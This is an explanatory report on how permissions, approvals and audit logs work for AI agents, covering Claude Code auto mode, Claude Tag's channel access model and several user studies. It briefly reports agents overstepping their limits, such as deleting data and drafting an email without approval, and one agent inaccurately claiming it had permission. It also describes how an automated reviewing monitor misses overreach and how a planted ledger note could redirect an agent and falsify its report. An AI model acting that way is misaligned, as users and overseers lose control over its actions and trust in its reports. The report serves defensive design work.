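5. The agent asks the server for the result, or the server notifies it. If she approved, the agent gets an access token.
6. The agent sends the token to the airline, which checks it and sells the ticket.

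The agent can't fake her answer, because it has no control over the phone and can't issue the token. But the message she reads may not match what the token allows. If she approves "€420 to Lisbon" but the token's scope is `bookings.write`, the agent could use it to buy something else. To prevent this, the server has to put the airline and the amount into the token as structured details, and the airline has to check them.

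Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge in the draft that CIBA fits poorly when the need for approval arises mid-task. Only the client, here the agent, can start the CIBA process. Suppose the agent has already sent its booking request when a program inside the airline's service detects that the ticket is non-refundable. That program isn't the client, so it can't use CIBA to ask for the user's approval. It would have to send the approval request back to the agent and keep the booking open while it waits. Kasselman and colleagues say this may need further design work.

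### Do people read what they approve?

An approval request sent to a person's phone proves who answered, but that person may have tapped "Approve" without reading it. South warns that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of authorization requests and begin to approve them by reflex. Central policies can reduce the number of requests, for example by sparing employees a consent screen for each tool, but South notes that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with the principle of least privilege.

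The best data on reflexive approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless, so these rates don't prove that people have stopped reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which is stronger evidence, although they may be objecting to a plan's design and not to any danger in it.

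Measuring attention directly requires planting a dangerous command and seeing who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor run this test on 1,053 paid professional testers, each of whom saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so developers working on their own code may do better. Still, the drop within a session fits South's warning.

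Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every command that starts with `python`, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

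### Automatic approval

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second language model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps.

Most actions never reach the reviewing model. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the model, which checks them against a list of forbidden kinds of action and against what the user asked for. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly.

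When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no, and anything it flags gets a slower second look. Anthropic published the errors in both directions:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
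| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Action let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Attempt let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless interruptions, but it lets through more actions that should have been stopped. The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

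In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had stopped. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

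An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no permission checks, so auto mode had very little to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of how much automatic review helps. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

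### When users write the rules

Standing rules might keep the user in charge without constant prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them.

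Participants in one group approved or refused each action themselves. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

People who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who decided everything and 10 for those with a model's help. But they stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions, while those who decided everything stopped 59.6% and those with a model's help stopped 53.9%. After statistical correction, the difference between writing rules and deciding everything remained significant, but the one between writing rules and having a model's help did not.

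The rules themselves did little harm. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision, and then said yes when the prompt came. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 on the spot. These are the approval rates among people who saw a prompt:

| Action nobody had requested | Decided everything | Model chose what to ask | Own rules |
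| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

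Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome the call to the airport even though she hadn't requested it. The last column also leaves out people whose rules decided the matter without a prompt, and Yan can't say why the rest approved more often. Nobody's money or data was at risk. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar when they were excluded.

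The choices about private information are harder to explain. Both actions in that category went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything the task required. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance which actions would come up, and "ask" probably seemed the cautious choice. Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would do before they choose, and proposing narrower rules based on their answers, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient.

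### Predicting the answer

If people tend to give the same answers, software might learn to answer for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data an imagined assistant should share with various tools. Each person answered 20 questions, five of which included data that the task didn't need.

People shared too much far more often than too little, and 97% shared something unnecessary at least once. When they mistakenly believed data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. They were warier of sensitive items, and withheld passport information in 54% of cases even though some tasks required it.

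Wu and colleagues then built a permission assistant that combines a language model, which reads a user's earlier decisions, with a method that finds people who have made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but it would have shared the data in 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only the requests it was confident about, but these were just 25.9% of the total, and it left the rest to the user.

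For a new user with no history, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below the 69% that approving everything would have achieved. With one to four earlier queries from the user, accuracy rose to 77.7%. The assistant learns what a user tends to choose, whether or not the choice is wise, so someone who shares too much could end up with an assistant that also shares too much. Wu and colleagues call their work a proof of concept.

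Janus, a project of the University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab, is a testbed for comparing ways of involving users in permissions. It applies the user's standing rules first, then passes any requests they don't settle to an assistant. The assistant can consult the user and turn one of her decisions into a broader rule. Yan reports that in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one. Such tests can expose a bad rule but can't show whether a real person would have noticed it.

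Another approach is to plan the work so that the agent needs to ask for approval less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, which builds on Fides, a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. Once the agent's model has read untrusted text, the agent needs approval for any action with serious consequences. Prudentia gives the agent these rules, so it can avoid opening an untrusted email when the task doesn't depend on what the email says.

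If the agent has to read the email, it can ask the user to vouch for it. Suppose the email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a sensitive action. By endorsing the email, the user gives one approval instead of ten. But if she misses a malicious eleventh item, her endorsement also allows the agent to act on that.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than Fides. Kolluri and colleagues tested it without human participants and assumed that a person would approve whatever a successful task required. Their figure therefore measures how often people would be asked for approval, not how well they would decide.

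### How often to ask

Asking at every step leaves each decision with the person who knows what she wanted, and it stopped the most overreach in Yan's study. Participants there saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and refused most of the excessive actions. But the testers who had already seen 50 prompts caught about one dangerous command in twenty, which suggests that attention runs out. Constant approval is therefore reasonable for a short personal errand, but not for an agent that runs hundreds of shell commands in an afternoon.

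Asking only about rare, high-impact steps should save people's attention for those decisions. But somebody has to recognise those steps in advance, and small steps can add up to serious harm. Even when the right actions are selected, people may approve ones they should reject. The model in Yan's study referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Supporters can answer that ten prompts for 18 actions is hardly rare, and that the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests people do engage with larger questions. They can also propose sorting actions by consequence, such as spending money or destroying data, and keeping running totals to catch harm that accumulates.

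The third option is to let a model decide within fixed limits. This would be worse for a person who reviews every action carefully, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person. Users also can't easily see why the model allowed an action. The argument for this option is that few people stay careful for long, and that the limits cap the damage when the model is wrong.

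That reply works only if the limits don't depend on the same model. Auto mode has "hard denies", which are actions the reviewing model is never supposed to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. But the model still has to recognise an action as a hard deny. A rule that ordinary software enforces, or a token that lacks the necessary permission, doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

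For long technical tasks, the evidence favours automatic review inside this firmer kind of limit, with a person deciding on the few irreversible steps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But most of the figures in favour of auto mode come from Anthropic, which sells it, and nobody has run a comparable test on everyday tasks such as shopping and email.

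### Ten actions from one task

Suppose a user tells her agent: "Book me an economy flight to Lisbon in a free week in March, for under €500, and email my sister the dates." The agent has read-only access to her calendar. Its possible actions could be sorted like this:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read when she is busy in March | Allow | The task needs it, and it changes nothing |
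| Search for fares | Allow | The information is public |
| Reserve a seat free of charge for 24 hours | Allow | It costs nothing and expires by itself |
| Email the dates to her sister's saved address | Allow | She named the recipient and the content |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket for €420 | Ask | It is within budget, but she can't undo it |
| Give the airline her passport number | Ask | The airline may need it, but it is sensitive |
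| Add the flight to her calendar | Ask | The agent would need new permission to make changes |
| Add €12 travel insurance | Deny | She didn't request it |
| Cancel a meeting to free up a week | Deny | She asked for a week that is already free |
| Send the itinerary to an address in a calendar invitation | Deny | The instruction came from a stranger's text |

The insurance could reasonably go under "ask", but a prompt would offer little protection against unwanted extras, because about half of the participants in Yan's study who saw a similar prompt said yes to insurance they hadn't requested. Even if the purchase is denied, the agent can still mention in its final message that insurance is available.

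The three questions can go into one request. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations and reusing an approval for as long as its conditions hold. The user would get one notification on her phone with the flight, price, refund terms, passport number and calendar entry, and she should be able to refuse any part of it. If she books flights every week, she might switch purchases under €500 to "allow" and rely on the payment service to enforce the limit.

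Her approval covers the ticket she saw. If the fare has risen to €460 by the time she answers, the agent has to ask again. If it has risen to €520, the agent has to stop and report back, and it can continue only if she sets a new budget.

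## Whose permissions apply when an agent works for a team?

The flight-booking agent takes instructions from one person, so her rights set a natural limit on what it may do. An agent in a team's chat channel takes instructions from several people whose rights differ. An engineer may be able to change the payments code while a product manager can't open it, and either might ask the agent why payments are failing.

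OAuth doesn't settle this, because its designers had a single user in mind. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may put someone's salary in an answer that the whole channel reads. This could happen even if every token is valid, and even though the officer agreed to the access. The agent has no standard way to limit its answers to information that everyone in the channel is allowed to see. A company could write access rules based on people's attributes, such as their department, though South expects complications with any such system. In October 2025, South found no popular protocol for agents that several people share.

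### How Claude Tag divides access by channel

Anthropic launched Claude Tag, its agent for Slack, in June 2026 and still labels it a public beta. An administrator decides what the agent's own accounts can reach from each channel. Anthropic says that what the agent can do "never changes based on who asked".

Anthropic gives two reasons for this. Agents now keep working long after the person who gave them the task has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager are debugging a problem together, no one person's permissions would always be right.

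Administrators usually grant access in bundles, which are named sets of connections, code repositories, allowed web domains and instructions. A bundle can apply to all of a company's Slack, to one workspace within it or to a single channel. According to Anthropic's setup guide, a channel normally gets everything from all three levels. The channel's own settings can add repositories but can't remove inherited ones. Anthropic wrote in its launch article that channel settings override the workspace's defaults, which is only partly true of the current product.

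A channel's credential can replace the workspace's, however. If the workspace and the channel each supply a key for the same data warehouse, the agent uses the channel's key, so an administrator could give one channel read-only access while the rest of the workspace can write. If the warehouse rejects the channel's key, the agent doesn't fall back on the workspace's key.

The agent uses a separate identity in each private channel and one shared identity across a workspace's public channels. In the engineers' private channel, for example, it can't use access that an administrator granted only to the lawyers' channel.

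The agent's memory has similar boundaries. It keeps notes for each channel. In public channels it can also save workspace notes, which it reads in every channel. In a private channel it saves only to that channel's notes. If a public channel becomes private, any workspace notes already saved from it stay shared until somebody deletes them. Public channels can have different bundles, so a workspace note could reveal a fact from one channel's sales database in a channel without access to it. This matters less if everyone concerned could have joined the first channel.

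By default, anyone in a channel can give the agent work and can redirect a running task by replying in its thread. Companies can limit this to members of their Claude organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to people with certain roles. The agent may still read an excluded person's replies in a thread as background, but it doesn't act on them. Anthropic doesn't offer a list of permitted people for a single channel, so to stop a product manager from using the agent in one channel, a company has to exclude him everywhere or remove him from the channel. An excluded person can still read the agent's answers to other people.

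The agent is off by default in channels that include guests from outside the company. An administrator can turn it on there, but it then has only the access attached directly to that channel, and guests can use that access too. Scheduled jobs run with the channel's access, no matter who set them up.

In one-to-one direct messages, the agent normally uses the sender's own connections. For a limited time, people who haven't connected a Claude account may be able to message the agent at the company's expense, and it then acts under its own identity. In group direct messages, the agent also uses its own accounts, with the access set for the workspace and for all of Slack.

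### Have the promised checks arrived?

In its launch article, Anthropic announced plans for two more controls. A temporary grant would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. With a user-level check, the agent would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it.

The user-level check had not shipped by early December 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, everyone in a channel still has the same access. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which run to 12 November, list neither control.

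The closest thing to a temporary grant is the use of personal connections in channels. In July, Anthropic's *How agent identity works* still limited these to direct messages. Now, if a user asks in a channel for a free slot in her calendar, the agent can show her a prompt that only she can see. She can refuse, let the agent use her connection, or let it do so only if she reviews every result before it appears in the channel. Other people's requests can't use her connection. Her approval lets the agent use her authority for a task, but it doesn't give the agent's own accounts any temporary access. She can also save her answer for future requests, in which case her approval is no longer one-time.

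South's finance officer could use this feature to ask about salaries in a channel. If she chose the plain "Allow", the agent would check its answer for sensitive content, including pay records, and hold back anything it recognised until she had seen it. Anthropic warns that this check is no guarantee, and that it doesn't account for whether other people in the channel have the same access as the requester. Anthropic recommends reviewing every result when the topic is sensitive.

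Claude Tag can identify itself to a company's gateway or cloud account with a signed token that lasts ten minutes. The token's subject identifies the organisation and the agent, but the token doesn't show which employee made the request, so the company can't use it to add the missing user-level check in its own systems.

### Four people, three repositories

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are engineers, Dan is a product manager, and all four share a channel with an agent. They have these rights to the company's code, where "change" includes reading:

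| | Website | Payments | Infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Change | Change | Read |
| Ben | Change | Read | None |
| Carla | Read | None | Change |
| Dan | Read | None | None |

If R(x) is the set of things person x may do, the union and the intersection of their rights are:

union = R(Ana) ∪ R(Ben) ∪ R(Carla) ∪ R(Dan)

intersection = R(Ana) ∩ R(Ben) ∩ R(Carla) ∩ R(Dan)

The union contains everything that at least one of the four people may do, and the intersection contains only what all four may do. Suppose an administrator has set the channel's profile to let the agent change the website and read the payments code. The table compares what each person can do through the agent with what they can do alone. Everyone keeps the access they have through their own account.

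| Rule | What the agent may do | Who gains | Who loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Union | Change all three | Everyone | Nobody |
| Intersection | Read the website | Nobody | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| Requester's rights | Whatever the person asking may do | Nobody | Nobody |
| Channel's profile | Change the website, read payments | Carla and Dan, who can now change the website and read payments | Ana, who can't change payments or read infrastructure, and Carla, who can't use infrastructure |
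| Profile and requester's rights together | As the profile for Ana and Ben; read the website for Carla and Dan | Nobody | Ana and Carla, as under the profile |

The union lets the agent do more than any of its users can. Even Ana can't change the infrastructure code herself, but under this rule Dan could have the agent do it. The intersection avoids this, but it only lets the agent read the website's code, which is little help to engineers who want a bug fixed.

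The table shows no problems with using the requester's rights because it covers only what people can tell the agent to do. If Ana asks about a payments bug, the agent may quote payments code in its answer, where Carla and Dan will see it. If Ben then replies in her thread and asks for a fix, the agent has to decide whether to use Ana's right to change the payments code or Ben's right only to read it. A job that runs at three in the morning may have no requester.

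The requester's rights therefore matter when the agent is about to change something, and the rights of everyone who can read the channel matter when it is about to post an answer. A system that checked both would let Ana have the agent change the payments code, as long as it didn't quote any of that code in the channel. Anthropic's planned check, in the last row, covers the requester but not the readers.

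Under the channel's profile, Dan can ask for a change to the website, but he may not be able to publish it. The agent submits its work as a pull request, and many companies require someone other than the author to approve a pull request before it takes effect. Claude Tag can weaken this safeguard when the person asking for the change has the right to approve it. GitHub stops authors from approving their own pull requests, but the author here is the agent. Anthropic warns that if a project requires only one approval, the person who asked for the change can approve and merge it alone, as Ben could with the website. Anthropic suggests requiring two approvals, either for all pull requests or only for the agent's.

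### Reading a repository through the agent

Dan can't open the payments repository, but under the channel's profile he can ask the agent to read it to him. Anthropic acknowledges this consequence and calls the arrangement unusual, but considers it a necessary step towards an access model for autonomous agents that serve several people.

There is a reasonable case for giving access to the channel. Dan could already ask Ben to look at the payments code and explain the bug, and the agent saves Ben the trouble. An administrator decided to give this channel access, and a security team can check that decision in one place instead of working out what each combination of people might be able to do. If the agent holds only accounts of its own, the channel also can't expose a member's private documents.

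The objection is that the agent becomes a confused deputy, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls "authorization laundering". The comparison with Hardy's compiler is imperfect, because nobody at Tymshare meant to let users overwrite the bills, whereas here an administrator meant to let the channel read the payments code. But Ben can decide what Dan needs to know, and the agent doesn't check this. The objection is also stronger when the administrator didn't realise who would get access or how much they would get.

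The Cloud Security Alliance notes that companies rarely keep track of who can call on a channel's agent, so access spreads as people join. In most Slack workspaces, anyone can join a public channel and then use whatever access its bundles grant the agent. Administrators can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as `inc-*` for incidents. Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can then give it a matching name, and the agent would have the incident team's access there. It advises keeping powerful credentials in private channels and out of broad patterns.

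What an agent can reach also depends on whose account was used to connect it to a service. Tenable, a security company, reports that for services such as Google Drive, Claude Tag reuses the credential of the administrator who connected them. If the administrator signed in with an everyday account, people in the channel could ask for documents that only the administrator should see. This would undercut Anthropic's assurance that a shared channel can never give people a way into someone's private documents. A company can reduce the risk by connecting a separate account with limited access.

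Anthropic does check an individual's rights at one point. A company can appoint a channel manager to set up the agent in a channel, and this person can add only repositories that their own GitHub account administers. This check prevents channel managers from using the agent to reach code they don't control, but Anthropic doesn't similarly check the people who later use the channel.

Anthropic addresses the broader problem by letting administrators limit the agent's access in a channel to what the channel's least-privileged member has. In the example, that member is Dan, so the agent could only read the website's code. Nobody would gain extra access through the agent, but it would lose most of its usefulness to Ana and Ben.

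They could get it back by setting up a private channel for the two of them. Their rights overlap as follows:

R(Ana) ∩ R(Ben) = {change website, read payments}

This is the same access as the original channel's profile, but now nobody gains anything they didn't already have, and Ben loses nothing. Anthropic's answer works best in small private channels with stable membership. If somebody later invites Dan, though, the agent's access doesn't narrow to match his, and an administrator has to notice and change it.

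A channel can't remove repositories it inherits from the workspace's defaults, so those defaults also have to be narrow. If they include the payments repository, Dan's channel has access to it.

### Should a company grant broad access early?

That makes it harder to follow another piece of Anthropic's advice, which is to give the agent generous access from the start and cut it back later. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that in its own use of Claude Tag each connected system makes the others more useful, because the agent can combine a Slack thread, a document, a ticket and a database query in one answer. The same article also recommends an approach much closer to least privilege, which is to start with basic access in a few channels, read the record of what the agent did, and add access "one deliberate grant at a time".

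*AI Agent Access Control*, from the identity software vendor Curity, argues that broad and lasting permissions, without temporary grants for exceptional cases, risk breaking least privilege. An agent that can draw on four systems for a useful answer can also cause a damaging leak from all four.

Giving an agent broad access from the start does have a practical advantage, because nobody knows in advance which connections a team will find useful. If the agent keeps being refused access, the team may never learn how useful it could be. This justifies connecting many low-risk sources, such as handbooks and project plans that every employee can already read, but not giving the agent early access to customer records or the right to change production systems. Anthropic similarly suggests using broad, low-risk tools in shared channels and keeping personal or team-specific ones in direct messages.

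### Why Cloudflare calls this the hard problem

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model already includes the user's authority in the limit on each task, so for a single requester it gives much the same result as the last row of the table. Silverlock considers serving several people a separate and harder problem, which he calls "multiplayer access control", and isn't comfortable claiming that anyone can build a complete solution today.

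In Silverlock's example, Alice can see revenue data and Bob can't. An agent summarises a thread using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question. If the agent uses Alice's data in its answer, it leaks that data to Bob. If it uses only what both can see, it loses much of the context that makes a shared agent useful. The system might also save an answer the agent prepared for Alice and reuse it when Bob asks the same question.

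Silverlock suggests attaching a label to every document, tool result and saved answer, recording where it came from and whose authority the agent used to get it. The system would compare the labels with the rights of the person asking, first before the data reaches the model and again before an answer goes out. Between those checks, however, the model may blend ten labelled documents into one paragraph, and Silverlock warns against relying on it to keep track of which label belongs to which sentence. The system could give the whole paragraph all ten labels, but then only people who may read all ten documents could see it.

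Telling the model to be discreet isn't enough either. Silverlock cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, which found privacy violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%. Until something better exists, Silverlock suggests either a separate piece of work for each person or one limited set of permissions that suits everybody. Claude Tag resembles the second option only when an administrator has limited the channel's permissions to those of its least-privileged member.

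### Personal assistants and independent agents

When somebody creates an agent, Context, a company that sells workplace agents, makes it either an assistant or an independent agent. Context's *Agents as first-class principals* (2026) describes an assistant as a private extension of one user. It gets its access from her, loses access when she does, and nobody else can use it. An independent agent has its own permissions and record of activity, and a company can share it among many people. Claude Tag makes roughly the same division within one product, with direct messages for personal work and channels for shared work.

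Context adds up all the permissions a shared agent has received, directly or through groups, then removes any that are explicitly denied. An administrator could therefore give an agent a group's access but withhold the payments repository. Claude Tag's inheritance doesn't allow this for a single channel. Permissions in Context can also expire on a set date, so an agent for a one-off project loses its access without anyone having to revoke it.

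Context also separates permission to use an agent from permission to change its settings. An administrator could let Ana and Ben, but not Dan, use a payments agent without letting any of them widen its access. But an independent agent still acts on its own authority, so if Dan gets permission to use it, he can learn things through it that he couldn't look up himself.

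## How do colleagues see what an agent is, what it may do and what it did?

The people who share a channel with an agent often had no part in setting it up. Before Ana gives it work, she needs to know what it can access and who is responsible for it. While it works, she needs to be able to distinguish its messages and code changes from her colleagues'. If something breaks, she needs a record of what the agent did and for whom.

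### Before the work: who owns it and what it can reach

An OAuth consent screen lists an agent's access, but only the person connecting the account sees it, and often only once. With Claude Tag, administrators choose the agent's accounts, repositories and standing instructions for each channel, according to Anthropic. Microsoft's agent directory adds a sponsor, whom an investigator can ask about an agent's purpose. Dan, who only uses the channel, takes part in none of these steps. For the agent he shares with Ana, Ben and Carla, a useful display might contain:

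| What colleagues need to know | Entry | What could go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers for it | Ana; the IT team manages its settings | Nobody knows whom to ask about an odd request |
| Whose accounts it uses | Its own | Dan assumes that it is using Ben's access |
| What it can read | Website and payments code | Ben doesn't realise that Dan can ask about payments |
| What it can change | Website code | Ana waits for a payments fix that it can't make |
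| Who can give it work | Anyone in the channel | A newcomer redirects a task that Ana started |

The display has to show the agent's current permissions, which may differ from those set for the channel. A Claude Tag channel can inherit repositories from the workspace, so a list of the channel's own settings could be empty even though the agent can change several projects. Permissions can also change during a task. Under Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet, an agent loses some of its access after it reads protected data, and a colleague who saw only the original list wouldn't understand why the agent can no longer open a support case.

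Listing every resource an agent can access may reveal confidential information. If a repository's name includes the name of a company the firm secretly plans to buy, everyone who can see the list learns about the plan. The display could show everyone who owns the agent and what kinds of access the agent has, but show the names of confidential resources only to people who can already open them.

### During the work: whose name appears

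The name that colleagues see depends on whose account the agent is using:

| Arrangement | Name on the work | What the name leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Tag in a shared channel | The Claude app | Who asked for the work |
| Claude Tag in a direct message | Usually the user | That an agent did the work |
| A code change requested in a direct message | The Claude GitHub App | Whose connection gave it access to the repository |
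| A Microsoft agent using its own access rights | The agent, in the log | Who asked for the work |
| An agent driving a user's browser | The user | That an agent was involved |

When an agent uses Ana's account, her colleagues see her name on everything it does. Suppose Ben asks whether a fix is safe to publish, and a reply under Ana's name says it is. He will reasonably assume that she has read the code, but if her agent wrote the reply, perhaps nobody has.

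Ana could add "written by my agent" to such messages, but she or her software would have to do it every time, and anyone can type or delete those words. An app account is more reliable because Slack marks its messages as coming from an app, whatever the text contains.

Authorship marks on code vary in the same way. Git, which most programmers use to track changes, stores an author's name and email address with each change, and it takes both from settings on the computer that made the change. A coding agent on Ana's laptop may therefore record her as the author. Some tools add a line that names the agent as a co-author, but she can remove it before she shares the change. A cryptographic signature proves only which key signed the change, and an agent on her laptop may be able to use her key. GitHub has better evidence of who opened a pull request, because the account or app that opened it had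 to authenticate first.

Even a reliable label may name only a product. If several teams use Claude Tag, a reviewer who sees "Claude" on a pull request can't tell from the name which team wanted the change, or who will fix it if it fails. The link back to the Slack conversation helps, but a reviewer from another team can't open it if the conversation took place in a private channel. Naming the requester and the agent's sponsor on the pull request itself would solve this.

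A label also has to change what colleagues do. A reviewer who sees that an agent wrote a change might read it more closely, or might assume that the person who requested it has already checked it. The experiments on approval prompts don't show which is more likely. Participants in Yan's study and in Anthropic's test with planted commands were supervising their own assistants, so they already knew that an agent was acting.

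To test directly whether an agent's name affects code review, experimenters could give reviewers the same code change with a planted fault, show half of them an agent's name and the rest a person's, and count how many in each group find the fault. They would also need to include changes without faults, since reviewers who reject everything with an agent's name on it would catch more faults too. To test permission displays, experimenters could show only some participants what the agent can access, then compare how many in each group notice when it goes beyond that or stop pasting confidential material into the channel.

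### After the work: the minimum record

Kasselman and colleagues treat records of an agent's behaviour as a security control as well as an operational aid. Their IETF draft requires lasting audit logs that reveal tampering, with at least the following information:

| Required information | What it establishes |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's authenticated identifier | Which agent acted, under a name that a system has checked |
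| The user or system that delegated authority, if any | Whose authority the agent used |
| The resource or tool | What the agent tried to reach |
| The action requested and the authorization decision | What it tried to do there, and whether the system allowed it |
| The time and a transaction or request identifier | When this happened, and which other entries belong with it |
| Any security check or risk level that influenced the decision | Whether, for example, the expected program was running on an approved machine |
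| Any revocation or other corrective step, and its cause | Why the agent's access changed |

Suppose Ben asks a coding agent to repair a broken link on the company's website, and the agent opens a pull request with authority that he has delegated to it. The entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-7301",
  "trace_id": "trace-5e19",
  "parent_id": "int-7298",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T14:05:12Z",
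  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/code-helper",
  "on_behalf_of": "ben@shop.example",
  "resource": "code.shop.example/website",
  "action": "pull_request.create",
  "decision": "allow",
  "posture": "expected program on managed server",
  "remediation": null,
  "outcome": "opened pull request 812",
  "token_hash": "sha256:9f2c..."
}
```

`trace_id` is the same in every entry that results from Ben's request, and `parent_id` points to the entry for the request itself. `remediation` is empty because nobody has had to correct anything. If Ben withdraws the agent's access at 14.20, a new entry will record that and his reason. `token_hash` is a fingerprint of the access token. An investigator can use it to find other entries that used the same token, but nobody can use it to get into the repository. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log such fingerprints or token identifiers,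 and never the full tokens.

The sample includes the outcome, which the required minimum does not. An "allow" decision shows only that the agent had permission to open the pull request, and GitHub might still have failed to open it. The minimum also leaves out the user's instructions. If the agent had repaired the link and also rewritten the checkout page, this entry would look the same. To detect the extra work, Ana would have to compare the code change with what Ben asked for.

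The `on_behalf_of` field can be empty for a shared agent even when a person requested the work. If the agent had used its own account, as Claude Tag does in channels, Ben would have made the request without delegating any authority to it. A company that wants to know who asked should record the requester separately.

A common way to make tampering visible is to chain the entries together. H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and the log stores with each entry:

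hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so anyone who alters entry 40 would also have to recalculate every later fingerprint. Whoever runs the log could do that, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside that person's control. The chain exposes later changes and deletions, but not actions that nobody logged or entries that were false from the start.

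### Why the agent's own account isn't evidence

Colleagues can ask an agent what it did, which is much easier than reading a log. Silverlock argues that the answer can supplement evidence from outside the model but can't replace it, because an attacker can influence a model's report in the same way as its actions. The model generates its answer from the material it has been given, which may include an attacker's instructions.

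When the finance team's nightly agent obeys the malicious note in a ledger, Cloudflare's design records each attempt it blocks. The note's author could also have told the agent to report an uneventful night, and an employee who relied on that report would have learned nothing about the attack.

An agent's explanation can also mislead without an attacker. Claude told Michael and Roesner that it had inferred permission for its unapproved email draft, but the browser's record showed a request with approval switched off. The founder of PocketOS put the agent's written confession in the title of his post about the deleted data. The confession may be accurate, but the hosting provider's record of the delete command is better evidence of what happened.

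Silverlock's design keeps its evidence in the Agent Activity Log. The system can add entries to this log but doesn't change existing ones. The entries come from the components that issue credentials, decide on access, run tool calls and control network traffic. Each entry identifies the task and its template, whoever started the task, the current actor and the component that enforced the rules. It also gives the operation, its scope and destination, the decision and the outcome. If the service reports how much data it returned, the entry includes that too.

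According to Silverlock, ordinary application logs often don't show whether data was read or deleted, or whom the action was for. An investigator needs to know whether an agent read ten thousand customer records, which may have caused a leak, or changed them, which may have left the company with false data. A log that links each event to its task and to the authority behind it also lets the investigator search for everything one agent did, or everything that agents did on one person's behalf.

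Claude Tag keeps a similar record, which Anthropic says covers every scheduled routine, memory write and network call the agent makes with its own credentials. The connected services also log those actions under the agent's accounts, so a company can compare the two records. But when the agent uses Ana's personal connection, the service's log may show only Ana.

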